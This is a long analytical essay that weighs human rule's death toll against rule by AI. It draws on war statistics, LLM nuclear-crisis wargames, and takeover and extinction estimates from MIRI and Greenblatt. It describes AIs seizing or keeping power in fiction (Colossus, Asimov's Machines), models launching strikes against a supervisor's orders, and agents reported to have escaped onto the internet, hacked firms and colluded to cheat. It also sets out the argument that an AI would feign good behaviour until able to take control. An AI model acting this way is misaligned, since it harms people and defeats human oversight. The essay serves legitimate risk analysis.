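Successes such as the vaccination of children in Somalia do not make up for the deaths, including those of families who starved in Anhui. But a ruler who replaced all human governments would take over their hospitals, harvests and vaccination programmes as well as their armies, and could manage any of these worse than they have.

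### Whether violence has declined

If human rule is becoming less deadly, the twentieth century is an unfairly harsh baseline for the twenty-first. Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has fallen over long stretches of history and that the present may be the most peaceful era yet. The evidence on war includes the absence of war between great powers since 1945, which historians call the long peace.

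Cirillo and Taleb reply that huge wars are so rare that seventy years without one is weak evidence that the risk has fallen. In their data, conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by more than a century. They also estimate that the true average toll of a large conflict is about twice the average in the historical record, because the record is too short to fully sample the worst cases.

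The reason lies in how the sizes of wars are distributed. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that the larger ones fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with *x* battle deaths is proportional to *x* raised to the power −1.53. A war at least ten times as deadly is therefore only about 3.4 times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds roughly three times as many expected deaths as the step below it, until the size of the world's population sets a limit. Clauset explains that if human heights followed a power law, a long line of very short people would occasionally include someone as tall as a skyscraper. An observer who had met only the short people would badly underestimate the average height.

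Clauset then asked whether the long peace is unusual. Wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths began about every 2.7 years between 1914 and 1939, but only every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. But when he simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, about 62 percent contained a stretch at least as calm. The calm would have to last roughly another century before the sizes and dates of wars alone could rule out luck. Clauset told Nautilus that a model with more information, such as who fought and why, might shorten the wait.

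Michael Spagat, an economist who studies war deaths, thinks Cirillo and Taleb draw too strong a conclusion. Spagat (2017), in *Pinker versus Taleb*, points out that they assume a model without a trend, find that the data do not rule it out, and then treat it as true. He imagines a coin that is fair for 500 tosses and then comes up heads in 35 of the next 50. A test of all 550 tosses would not detect the change, because the fair tosses so outnumber the unfair ones, but a test of the last 50 would. Clauset did compare the periods before and after the war and could not rule out an unchanged risk, but Spagat expects the same data could not rule out a falling risk either. He also complains that Cirillo and Taleb had refused to share their dataset. He considers the dispute roughly a tie on war data alone.

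Later statistical work has not settled whether war has declined. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) found that the pattern of battle deaths changed in the 1830s, around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and again around 1994. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) also reports a change in the battle deaths of wars between states. But van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, found no evidence of a decline in the raw sizes of wars.

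Some of the disagreement is about whether to divide deaths by world population. Clauset objects that this nearly always produces an apparent decline because the population has grown so fast, and that it assumes a larger Canadian population would make a war in Yemen more violent. He is right that this is a poor way to model what causes wars, but the share of people killed matters more than the total for judging how rulers have treated people, because it measures the danger each person faced. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) also considers it misleading to compare centuries by the number of dead alone.

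Pinker never relied only on death counts. *Fooled by Belligerence*, his 2012 reply to an earlier essay by Taleb, also cites the decline of conscription, smaller military budgets relative to national income, and the near-disappearance of territorial conquest. The last of these is weaker evidence since Russia invaded Ukraine. In the 2025 interview, Pinker conceded that recent wars had wiped out about 30 years of progress on war deaths, and 2025 was deadlier than 2024.

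It seems that deaths in war fell a great deal after 1945 but have risen again in recent years, and that nobody can yet say whether the risk of an enormous war also fell. Pinker replies that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive, a point both sides could accept.

### The risk of nuclear war

That possibility is the human record's strongest support for AI rule. So far the argument has compared AI with past deaths, but the alternative to AI rule is a future under human rulers with nuclear weapons. Clauset's model, which assumes that nothing has changed since 1823, implies a 43 percent chance per century of another war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. The model does not account for what nuclear weapons would add. Survivors compile the historical record, so it cannot include a catastrophe that kills everyone, and the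 past toll may understate the danger even if historians count it carefully.

People have come close to nuclear war by accident. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the superpowers were dreadful, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and ground radar showed none. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently set off the warning. It is uncertain how close this came to war, since Soviet leaders might have waited for confirmation even if Petrov had reported an attack. But it is alarming that so much may have depended on the judgement of one officer, who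 could have been wrong.

Small yearly risks accumulate. A 0.1 percent yearly chance of a large nuclear war becomes about 10 percent over a century, and a 0.5 percent yearly chance becomes about 39 percent. Nobody knows the true figure. If a century with a large nuclear war scores 5 on the invented scale used earlier, where the average human government scores 50, human rule has an expected score of about 46 at the lower risk and 32 at the higher. The probability of alignment needed to justify the earlier gamble on an AI of unknown values then falls from 83 percent to 76 percent at the lower risk and 54 percent at the higher.

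Nuclear risk can make the gamble on AI rule considerably more attractive. It is a much weaker reason to gamble on an AI that people know to be misaligned, because that AI might start a nuclear war itself or do something equally bad. The calculation also assumes that humans won't reduce the risk themselves. They have already cut the world's nuclear arsenals from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. The remaining warheads could still destroy most large cities, but more cuts, longer launch times and better warning systems could lower the risk further.

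### One AI government against four baselines

Suppose an AI government caused 50 violent deaths a year per 100,000 people through repression and war. The table compares that rate with four versions of the human record.

| Baseline | Violent deaths per 100,000 people per year | How the AI compares |
|---|---|---|
| Khmer Rouge, Cambodia, 1975–78 | About 8,000 | 160 times less deadly |
| World average, 1900–87 | About 85 | Somewhat less deadly |
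| World average, 2025 | About 3 | About 17 times deadlier |
| Best-governed countries | Close to 0 | Incomparably deadlier |

The Cambodian rate comes from Rummel's estimate that the Khmer Rouge killed over 31 percent of the population in less than four years. The average for 1900–87 divides his original 203 million deaths by 88 years and by an average world population of about 2.7 billion. The 2025 figure comes from the Uppsala programme, which counts fewer kinds of death than Rummel did. Even if his method gave a count five times higher, the AI would still be more than three times deadlier than human rulers were that year.

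This AI would kill a smaller share of the population each year than Pol Pot did as leader of the Khmer Rouge, and a smaller share than human rulers did for most of the twentieth century. In today's world, that would still be about 4 million people a year, including about 2,800 in Norway. A fair baseline is what would happen without the AI, so the figure for 2025, with an allowance for the risk of a much larger war, is a better starting point than Pol Pot or the average since 1900.

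Even a comparison with the twentieth-century average favors the AI, because most governments killed far fewer people than that average suggests. Rummel attributed over 151 million of the 170 million government murders he counted to just fifteen regimes. He argued that the less anyone could restrain a government, the more people it killed. By his original count, democracies committed about 1 percent of these murders. If he is right, the worst of the record is evidence against giving power to any ruler whom nobody can restrain, including an AI.

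Rummel calculated his figure for democracies before he added the 50 million colonial deaths, and some colonial powers, including Britain and France, were democracies at home for much of the century. Attributing those deaths to democracies could raise their share considerably. But the people who died in the colonies mostly had no vote and no lawful way to remove the officials who ruled them, so their deaths are consistent with Rummel's explanation even if they undermine his comparison.

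## Whether a machine ruler would end war

Rogan's hope that wars would stop once AI controlled the weapons is almost as old as the computer. On 28 December 1948 the French newspaper Le Monde published "A new science: cybernetics. Towards the machine of government?" (title as translated in Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*) by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic. Dubarle was reviewing a book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He imagined a governing machine that would make up for the inadequate minds and institutions of politics, "for better or worse, who knows?" (as translated at the head of a later essay, *The Cybernetic Hypothesis*). *La machine à gouverner* (Triclot, 2010) calls the idea a dystopia at the birth of computing.

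Wiener quoted Dubarle's article at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950. Dubarle's machine would collect information about production, markets and public opinion, and use average human psychology to predict how events would probably develop. It might serve many states or a single world government. Either way, the state that owned it would be the best-informed player in every political game, and could give everyone else a choice between ruin and cooperation on its terms. Dubarle feared a world state that used deliberate injustice to secure the statistical happiness of the masses.

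The machine in the article has no goals of its own and serves whatever the state wants. In his first reply, Wiener said he thought the machines of his time were far too crude to take control of humanity by themselves. He worried instead that a group of people who owned them would use them to increase its power over everyone else.

Wiener's second reply holds up better. He argued that a machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions literally, so people should not let it decide their conduct until they have examined the principles on which it acts. A machine that can learn, which he compared to a wish-granting djinnee in a bottle, need not make the decisions people would have made, or even ones they could accept. The AI systems of 2026 are learning machines, so whether one would bring peace depends on what it has learned to pursue.

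### Two fictional peacemakers

Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict", published in June 1950, is set in 2052. Four computers called the Machines run the economies of the world's four regions, and war has disappeared because nobody has an economic reason to fight. But small things are going wrong, such as a canal falling behind schedule and a steel company producing too much. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, suspects sabotage and consults the robot psychologist Susan Calvin.

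Calvin works out that the Machines are making the errors on purpose. The people who lose money or position belong to a movement that opposes the Machines, and the Machines are quietly moving them out of influential jobs. Asimov's robots must never injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Machines have extended this rule to humanity as a whole and concluded that losing their own position would harm humanity. Calvin finds this wonderful. Byerley is less sure, since people no longer have any say in their future and the Machines will not tell them where it leads.

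Asimov assumes that the Machines have the right goal because engineers built it into their brains, but nobody in the story can check this. A Machine that sidelined its critics for humanity's benefit would look much the same to Byerley as one that did so to keep its power.

In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a supercomputer control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can interfere with it. Colossus discovers a similar Soviet machine and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines fire missiles until the governments reconnect them, and then they combine. Engineers later secretly try to disable the missiles, but Colossus detects this and detonates two warheads in their silos.

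In its closing broadcast, Colossus offers people a choice between obeying and dying, much like the one Dubarle had described. It also argues for its own rule. "The object in constructing me was to prevent war," it says, adding that it has achieved this. It says that people have always been their own worst enemies and that its control will put an end to this.

The film assumes a machine that pursues the goal its designers gave it and ignores everything they left out. The designers wanted to prevent war so that people could go on living as they chose, but they told the machine only to prevent war. Colossus is therefore a misaligned AI that keeps its promise, apart from the attacks it used to establish its authority. It also compares its own killings with the larger ones it says it will prevent, which is the kind of comparison Bandura describes.

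### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Neither story shows that a real AI would want peace, but researchers can put current systems in charge of imaginary countries and watch what they do. They mostly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues let models run several nations at once. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, building up arms and in rare cases launching nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from 2025 for 12 newer ones. These results included nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

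In the most detailed study so far, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, with each model facing each rival six times and itself once. The models led two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and chose from 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Once a player was using the nuclear options, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the software would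 replace its choice with one up to three steps higher, to represent an accident. Only the affected player learned that the escalation was accidental. Nine games could run for 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for military targets, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one threatened strategic strikes, which would destroy cities. The results for each model, in percent, count a game against itself as two appearances:

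| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Made strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

All-out war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. Gemini did so on the fourth turn of a scenario in which Payne had told both sides that an enemy attack was imminent. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and the accident rule raised it to all-out war.

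The models rarely backed down. Eight of the 30 options involved conceding something, even if only symbolically, and no model chose any of them during the tournament. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 shows how misleading it can be to judge a model from a few games. In the games without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in one appearance out of six and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent of its games. Someone who had watched only the games without a deadline would have thought it a cautious leader, perhaps too cautious.

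Whether two copies of the same AI got along depended on the model. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear options on the fourth turn, and one had won by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, the only game in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. If every country replaced its leaders with the same AI, wars might stop or get worse, depending on which AI it was.

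### How far to trust the games

Payne's rules favoured escalation. The more aggressive side gained ground, and the victory conditions did not include the number of deaths. Strategic threats earned little territory until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. Payne hid the numerical values of the options, so the models may not have known exactly how the scoring worked, but they could see territory changing hands.

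The scenarios also encouraged the models to escalate. In one, Payne told them that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the imprisonment or execution of the leadership. He described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, with a high tolerance for risk. These instructions alone would have made a model that played its part faithfully more warlike. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under identical instructions, so the instructions cannot have determined everything. That is a good reply to the charge that he scripted the outcome, but all three models could still have been more peaceful in a different game.

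He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models might behave differently. The companies have since replaced all three models he tested. He also had no human players for comparison, which matters because the argument for AI rule compares AI with humans. In an older study that simulated a conflict between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues found that language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

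The machines compare poorly with human leaders on nuclear use. Human leaders have failed in other ways since 1945, but no government has used a nuclear weapon in war in that time, so an AI could only match their record. Payne cautions that eighty years is a short period and that we can study only the crises that ended well. In a separate post about the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), he calls the results "sobering".

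When pollsters asked young Americans whether an AI should control the world's largest militaries, 35 percent supported the idea. A few months later, however, Payne wrote that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions".

### A test that found more restraint

A larger study later in 2026 had calmer results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 scenarios written by experts. About half the scenarios were crises in which a state had to decide how far to escalate. The model could take no forceful action, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording, asked each question five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

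Nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers about escalation, and none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Threats made up 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. In scenarios about whether a country should build nuclear weapons, nearly every answer was no.

These figures are not directly comparable with Payne's, because he counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used nuclear weapons most often in the later study, did so in 1.9 percent of its answers. An average game of Payne's had about 31 decisions, counting both players. If every decision carried an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include it. That is less than half of Payne's figure, so the models seem to have been more restrained in the later study. But a ruler faces more than one crisis, and the overall chance of nuclear use rises with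 each one.

The format probably explains much of the difference. Jensen and colleagues asked a single question each time, with no opponent who could retaliate and no score to defend. They also tested alarming language by adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased the rate of nuclear threats and use by about 4 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and about 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2, the model it affected most. But a couple of sentences are much weaker than Payne's scenarios, so his wording could have had a considerably larger effect.

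Restraint in a crisis did not always extend to arms control. Asked whether to cooperate with an arms-control agreement, Gemini and GLM-4.7 declined about 70 percent of the time. Some of these refusals may reflect the lack of any option besides cooperating or not cooperating. When the researchers added "None of the above" in a small follow-up, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

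The answers also changed in ways that should worry anyone choosing a ruler. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. In otherwise identical situations, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in an average of 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some differences between countries may be sensible, because real states have different nuclear policies. A change caused by language is harder to defend, but *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

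Researchers disagree about how to interpret such simulations. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame between two AI-led nuclear states with a border dispute, and answer the question in their title with "We Don't Know". Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that in open-ended games a language model may both play the countries and decide the outcomes of their moves. If the model acting as referee tends to describe events as escalating, the players will seem to have caused a war that the referee partly invented. Payne avoided that problem by calculating the results of each move with fixed rules. Matlin thinks such games are useful for finding failures in AI systems, but that success in one should not count as proof of safety.

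All this is weak evidence about how a future AI would govern, but it counts against the idea that machines are peaceful by nature, because the same model can seem pacifist in one test and take gambles in another. In each of these experiments, the researchers also gave the AI a country to lead and a rival to deal with, and replacing human leaders with AI systems leaves that rivalry in place.

### A chatbot's error about a Chinese ship

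Armed forces already use AI in ways that could start a war by accident. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes one such case. According to an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

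According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot produced a false conclusion from classified and public information. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to format the report, and sent it up the chain of command. U.S. commanders took it for an ordinary report and prepared to board the ship. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, found out how the analyst had produced it, and stopped the operation.

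CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the intelligence report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The claim about war may be exaggerated, because boarding the ship would almost certainly have caused a diplomatic crisis, but China might not have responded with force. The sources also said that similar mistakes had happened before and that the US military has no standard rules across its services for catching AI errors when it selects targets.

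The chatbot was a tool that made an error. It did not choose to confront China and had no authority over the aircraft. A human analyst failed to check its answer, and human commanders acted on it. The incident is therefore almost no evidence of what an AI would do if it could choose between war and peace, and opponents of AI rule should not present it as a case of a machine trying to start a war.

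The incident is still relevant to the promise of peace, because a ruler needs correct information as well as good intentions. An AI that wanted to prevent war could order the same boarding if it believed the same false report. In the actual incident, human officials could doubt the report and had the power to call off the operation. Petrov had a similar role in 1983, when he doubted the warning from his satellites. Giving an AI command of the weapons could remove the people in that position, unless its designers built in an independent check that could overrule it. More capable systems will probably make fewer such errors, but a ruler that no one could correct would need to make very few.

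### Peace through a monopoly of force

A better argument that a machine could end war relies on its power, not on its being gentle or wise. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that people without a common power to keep them in awe live in a condition of war. In a well-run country, neighbours who dispute a boundary don't usually fight over it, because a court can settle the matter and the police can enforce the ruling. Countries have no such authority above them, but an AI that controlled all the world's serious weapons could become one.

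The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why this might work even between governments that detest each other. Suppose two states want a province worth 100 to each of them. A war would give each an even chance of winning it and do 20 worth of damage to each, so each can expect 30 from fighting (50 minus 20). Dividing the province equally would give each 50, so both should prefer that. They may still fight, for instance because one expects the other to grow stronger and demand the rest later. An AI with a monopoly of force could guarantee the settlement. Neither state would have the means to launch a surprise attack, so the AI could also remove the fear of one, which Payne wrote into one of his seven scenarios.

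One AI in control of every army could plausibly end wars between states, even if it were not aligned. An AI whose only goal was to make steel might suppress wars because they damaged its factories.

An AI monopoly on weapons would require all countries to hand over control to the same system, or to several systems that reliably act as one. If only one country did so, it would become an AI-led state among human-led rivals, and if several did so with different AIs, the world would look more like Payne's tournament. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, Russia and China, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An AI could try to overcome their refusal by force, as Colossus does, but that might cause the worst war in history before it brought permanent peace.

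Wars between states were a small minority of the conflicts in 2025, although the deadliest conflict was one of them. In most of the others, a government was fighting armed groups that had already broken its monopoly of force at home. An AI might prevent rebellions better than human governments do, either by removing the grievances that cause them or by watching everyone and arresting people before they act. The number of rebellions would fall in both cases.

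Ending war would not settle how people live afterwards, though supporters of AI rule often treat it as if it would. War requires at least two sides able to fight, so a ruler with all the weapons can kill as many of its subjects as it likes without starting one, and statisticians would not count the dead as war deaths. China's famine of 1959–61 happened under a government that had no armed rival on the mainland. How people fare under a monopoly of force depends on the ruler's aims, and Wiener said people should find out a machine's aims before obeying it.

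An informal experiment suggests that a peacekeeping AI might treat people unequally by nationality. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models to lead a country whose enemy was about to kill 1,000 of its civilians. They could stop the attack only by ordering a strike that would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Four of the five models usually ordered the strike, whatever the nationality of the people it would kill. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered it in none of 32 trials when it would kill Americans, in 13 when it would kill French people, and in 27 when it would kill Chinese people. When Fitoussi had the model play both sides of the same confrontation, it struck China on behalf of the United States in 10 of 12 trials but never struck the United States on behalf of China.

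This is a blog post with small samples, and the pattern did not appear in Opus 5.5, a related model from the same company. Fitoussi also did not test an AI with a monopoly of force. But such an AI would regularly have to decide whose lives to risk to stop an attack or put down a revolt. If it had Sonnet's pattern, it could keep the peace between China and the United States for a century while accepting far more Chinese deaths than American ones.

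## How bad rule by a misaligned AI could be

A ruler with a monopoly of force can keep the peace and still kill or torment its subjects. The claim that a misaligned AI would rule no worse than humans have therefore depends on what the AI would do with its power. It might kill everyone, let people live but give them no say in how the world is run (which researchers call disempowerment), or keep them alive in conditions worse than death. Researchers disagree widely about how likely each outcome is, but the claim can fail even if the worst outcomes are unlikely, because they would do far more harm than anything in human history.

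### The case that everyone would die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, are the best-known defenders of the view that a misaligned AI would kill everyone. They wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's essay *The Problem*, written mainly by their colleague Rob Bensinger, gives the reasoning in steps.

The essay starts from the claim that AI will surpass human ability. Computers are faster than brains and easier to expand, and in games such as Go they passed the best humans soon after matching them. The essay is about superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people at everything, including science and war.

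Such an AI would pursue goals persistently, because long and difficult tasks require it. Stockfish, the leading chess program, changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them but keeps playing to win. An AI that could run a large engineering project would need similar persistence to deal with unexpected problems. If people tried to switch it off or change its goals, they would be obstructing what it was trying to achieve.

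An AI ruler would probably have the wrong goals. Developers can reward behaviour, but they can't reliably give an AI a particular goal or check which goal it has. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced people who love sweet and fatty food, even when it harms them. Testing may not reveal the problem, since an AI that wanted to take power would have a reason to behave well until it could.

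The argument is that a misaligned AI might kill people because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and control, and people need air, water, food and sunlight that the AI could use for something else. People could also build a second AI with different goals, so the first might kill them to prevent competition. Or it might build so many factories that their heat and waste made the Earth uninhabitable. The AI could do any of this without hating people, just as builders clear crabgrass from a construction site without hating it.

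MIRI argues that a superintelligence would be able to wipe out humanity, and asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans. These scientists would do about two hundred years of thinking each week, although experiments would slow them down. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively.

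Events in 2026 gave some support to the middle of this argument. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission and hacked other companies. Groups of agents cooperated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These events show that AI systems can pursue goals their developers did not want and gather resources to do so. They are much weaker evidence that an AI would want the whole planet or care nothing for the people on it.

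### Why an AI might spare people

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt rejects the view that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. He agrees that an all-powerful AI with no reason to keep people alive would end up killing them, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he thinks a very small reason would often be enough, because keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space.

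Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small reason to spare people at about 85 percent. Training might leave it with a slight concern for them. Other beings, such as aliens it met or expected to meet, might also reward it for sparing them. A small reason could still fail to save anyone if the AI was in a hurry, if several AIs were racing each other to expand, or if saving people was so low a priority that the AI never did it. Greenblatt puts the chance of such failures at about 20 percent, which leaves a roughly 70 percent chance that a small reason exists and is enough.

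He then adds two other causes of death:

| Cause | Chance that everyone dies | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15 percent | About 30 percent of people die, on average |
| The AI wants to kill people, or to do something equivalent to them | 4 percent | 8 percent chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not kill everyone | 5 percent | About 25 percent of people die, on average |

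Greenblatt estimates a 25 percent chance of human extinction if misaligned AIs take over, and on average expects about half of all people to die. He calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. He also counts some changes to a person as death, such as rewiring their brain without consent so that they approve of the AI.

The result depends heavily on the 85 percent chance that an AI would care at least a little. One reader, replying to Greenblatt, put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent, arguing that developers who managed to give an AI real concern for people would probably have succeeded well enough to prevent the takeover. If the chance is 12 percent, the chance that the AI has a small reason to spare people and that this reason is enough falls from roughly 70 percent to about 10, and the estimate of extinction ends up close to MIRI's. Nobody has run an experiment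 that could settle which figure is right, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

Survival might also be unpleasant. Greenblatt writes that an AI that cared only slightly about humans might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, because preserving the Earth would take more resources than preserving its inhabitants.

Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone worse. MIRI considers this as another reason for hope, but it protects the weaker party only while the stronger one gains more by trading with them than by taking what they have. Once people had cars, they no longer needed most of their horses, and the possibility of working for less did not save the surplus horses.

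### The break-even probability

If an AI takeover had about a 2.4 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise killed nobody, its expected death toll would match that of a century of human misrule. This probability is the number of people whom misrule kills in a century divided by the number of people alive. The calculation uses 200 million deaths, which is close to several estimates for the twentieth century, and a population of 8.3 billion.

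That figure compares deaths from a smaller population with deaths from today's, which makes human rule look better than it should. The toll would be far higher if people died now at the twentieth-century rate, and far lower if the rate stayed at its 2025 level.

| Assumption about a century of human rule | Deaths | Break-even chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Violent death rate stays at its 2025 level | 25 million | 0.3 percent |
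| Same number of deaths as in the twentieth century | 200 million | 2.4 percent |
| Rummel's later total, with battle deaths | 300 million | 3.6 percent |
| Same death rate as in 1900–87 | 700 million | 8.4 percent |

Greenblatt's estimate of 25 percent is about ten times the basic break-even and three times the highest one in the table. His estimate also includes takeovers that kill many people but not all. A takeover that killed half of the world's 8.3 billion people would kill 4.15 billion, about twenty times the 200 million.

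Some people inside the industry also give high figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, according to Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. That figure accounts for the possibility that no AI takes over, so if an AI would have to take over before it could kill everyone, the chance of extinction given a takeover must be at least as high, and probably higher.

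Other estimates cover more than extinction. Wennerberg quotes Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, as saying there is "maybe" a 20 percent chance that misaligned AI will stop people living normally within a year. That includes people being enslaved or caught up in a war, so the figure should not be used in the calculation as a chance of extinction.

All these numbers are guesses, and even one person can give very different ones. According to MIRI, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has called a 10 percent chance of extinction within twenty years reasonable, but has also said that he actually thinks the risk is above 50 percent. The break-even point is useful because it doesn't require a precise estimate. Someone who argues for AI rule on the basis of death tolls has to be confident that the chance of extinction is below a few percent.

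### Extinction and future generations

The calculation treats a 2.4 percent chance of killing everyone as equal to the certain death of 200 million people. Derek Parfit, a philosopher at Oxford, gave a reason to think extinction is much worse than this calculation assumes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 percent. He believed the difference between the second and third was very much greater than the difference between the first and second, though he thought most people would say the opposite.

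His reason was that most of human history might still lie ahead. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth could remain habitable for another billion years. With today's population, a war that killed 99 percent would leave 83 million people, about as many as live in Germany, and their descendants could rebuild. Killing those 83 million too would end human history.

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) roughly estimates how many future lives extinction would prevent. If humanity lasted another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and each living 80 years, about 100 trillion people would live. One percentage point of extinction risk would then mean a trillion fewer lives on average, five thousand times the 200 million.

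Some philosophers reject that sum because they hold that people who never exist lose nothing. On their view, extinction is terrible mainly for those who die in it. Someone who agrees can still think a takeover would be worse than the human record, since the break-even calculation counts only people alive now. If future people do count for much, the comparison depends almost entirely on whether humanity is more likely to die out under an AI or under human rulers, and past massacres hardly affect it.

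Human rulers could cause extinction too, which counts in the AI's favour. If human rule has a probability *q* of ending in extinction within the century, the break-even for deaths among the living rises to *q* + (1 − *q*)*T*/*N*. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that engineered pandemics would destroy humanity's future within a century at about 1 in 30. If destroying humanity's future means extinction, and an AI ruler would prevent it, the break-even rises from 2.4 to 5.7 percent. Ord put the chance that misaligned AI would destroy humanity's future at about 1 in 10.

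Parfit's comparison needs adjusting for an AI takeover that leaves survivors. The survivors of a nuclear war would have a ruined planet to themselves, whereas the survivors of a takeover would still have the AI to contend with. If it kept eighty-three million people in a shelter, civilisation might be no more likely to be rebuilt than if they had died.

### Survival without a say

AI could leave people worse off without killing anyone or seizing power suddenly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control through many small changes, each of which seems sensible at the time. Companies, governments and cultures serve human needs partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and anyone who wants to spread an idea needs people to repeat it. If AI can fill these roles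 more cheaply, these institutions have less reason to serve human needs.

The losses would reinforce each other. A government that collected most of its taxes from automated companies could ignore its voters, and the companies could spend part of their profits lobbying it for favorable laws. Voters who objected could no longer go on strike or count on soldiers refusing to fire on them. Oil states offer a partial precedent, since a ruler funded by oil revenue has less need of the public's consent.

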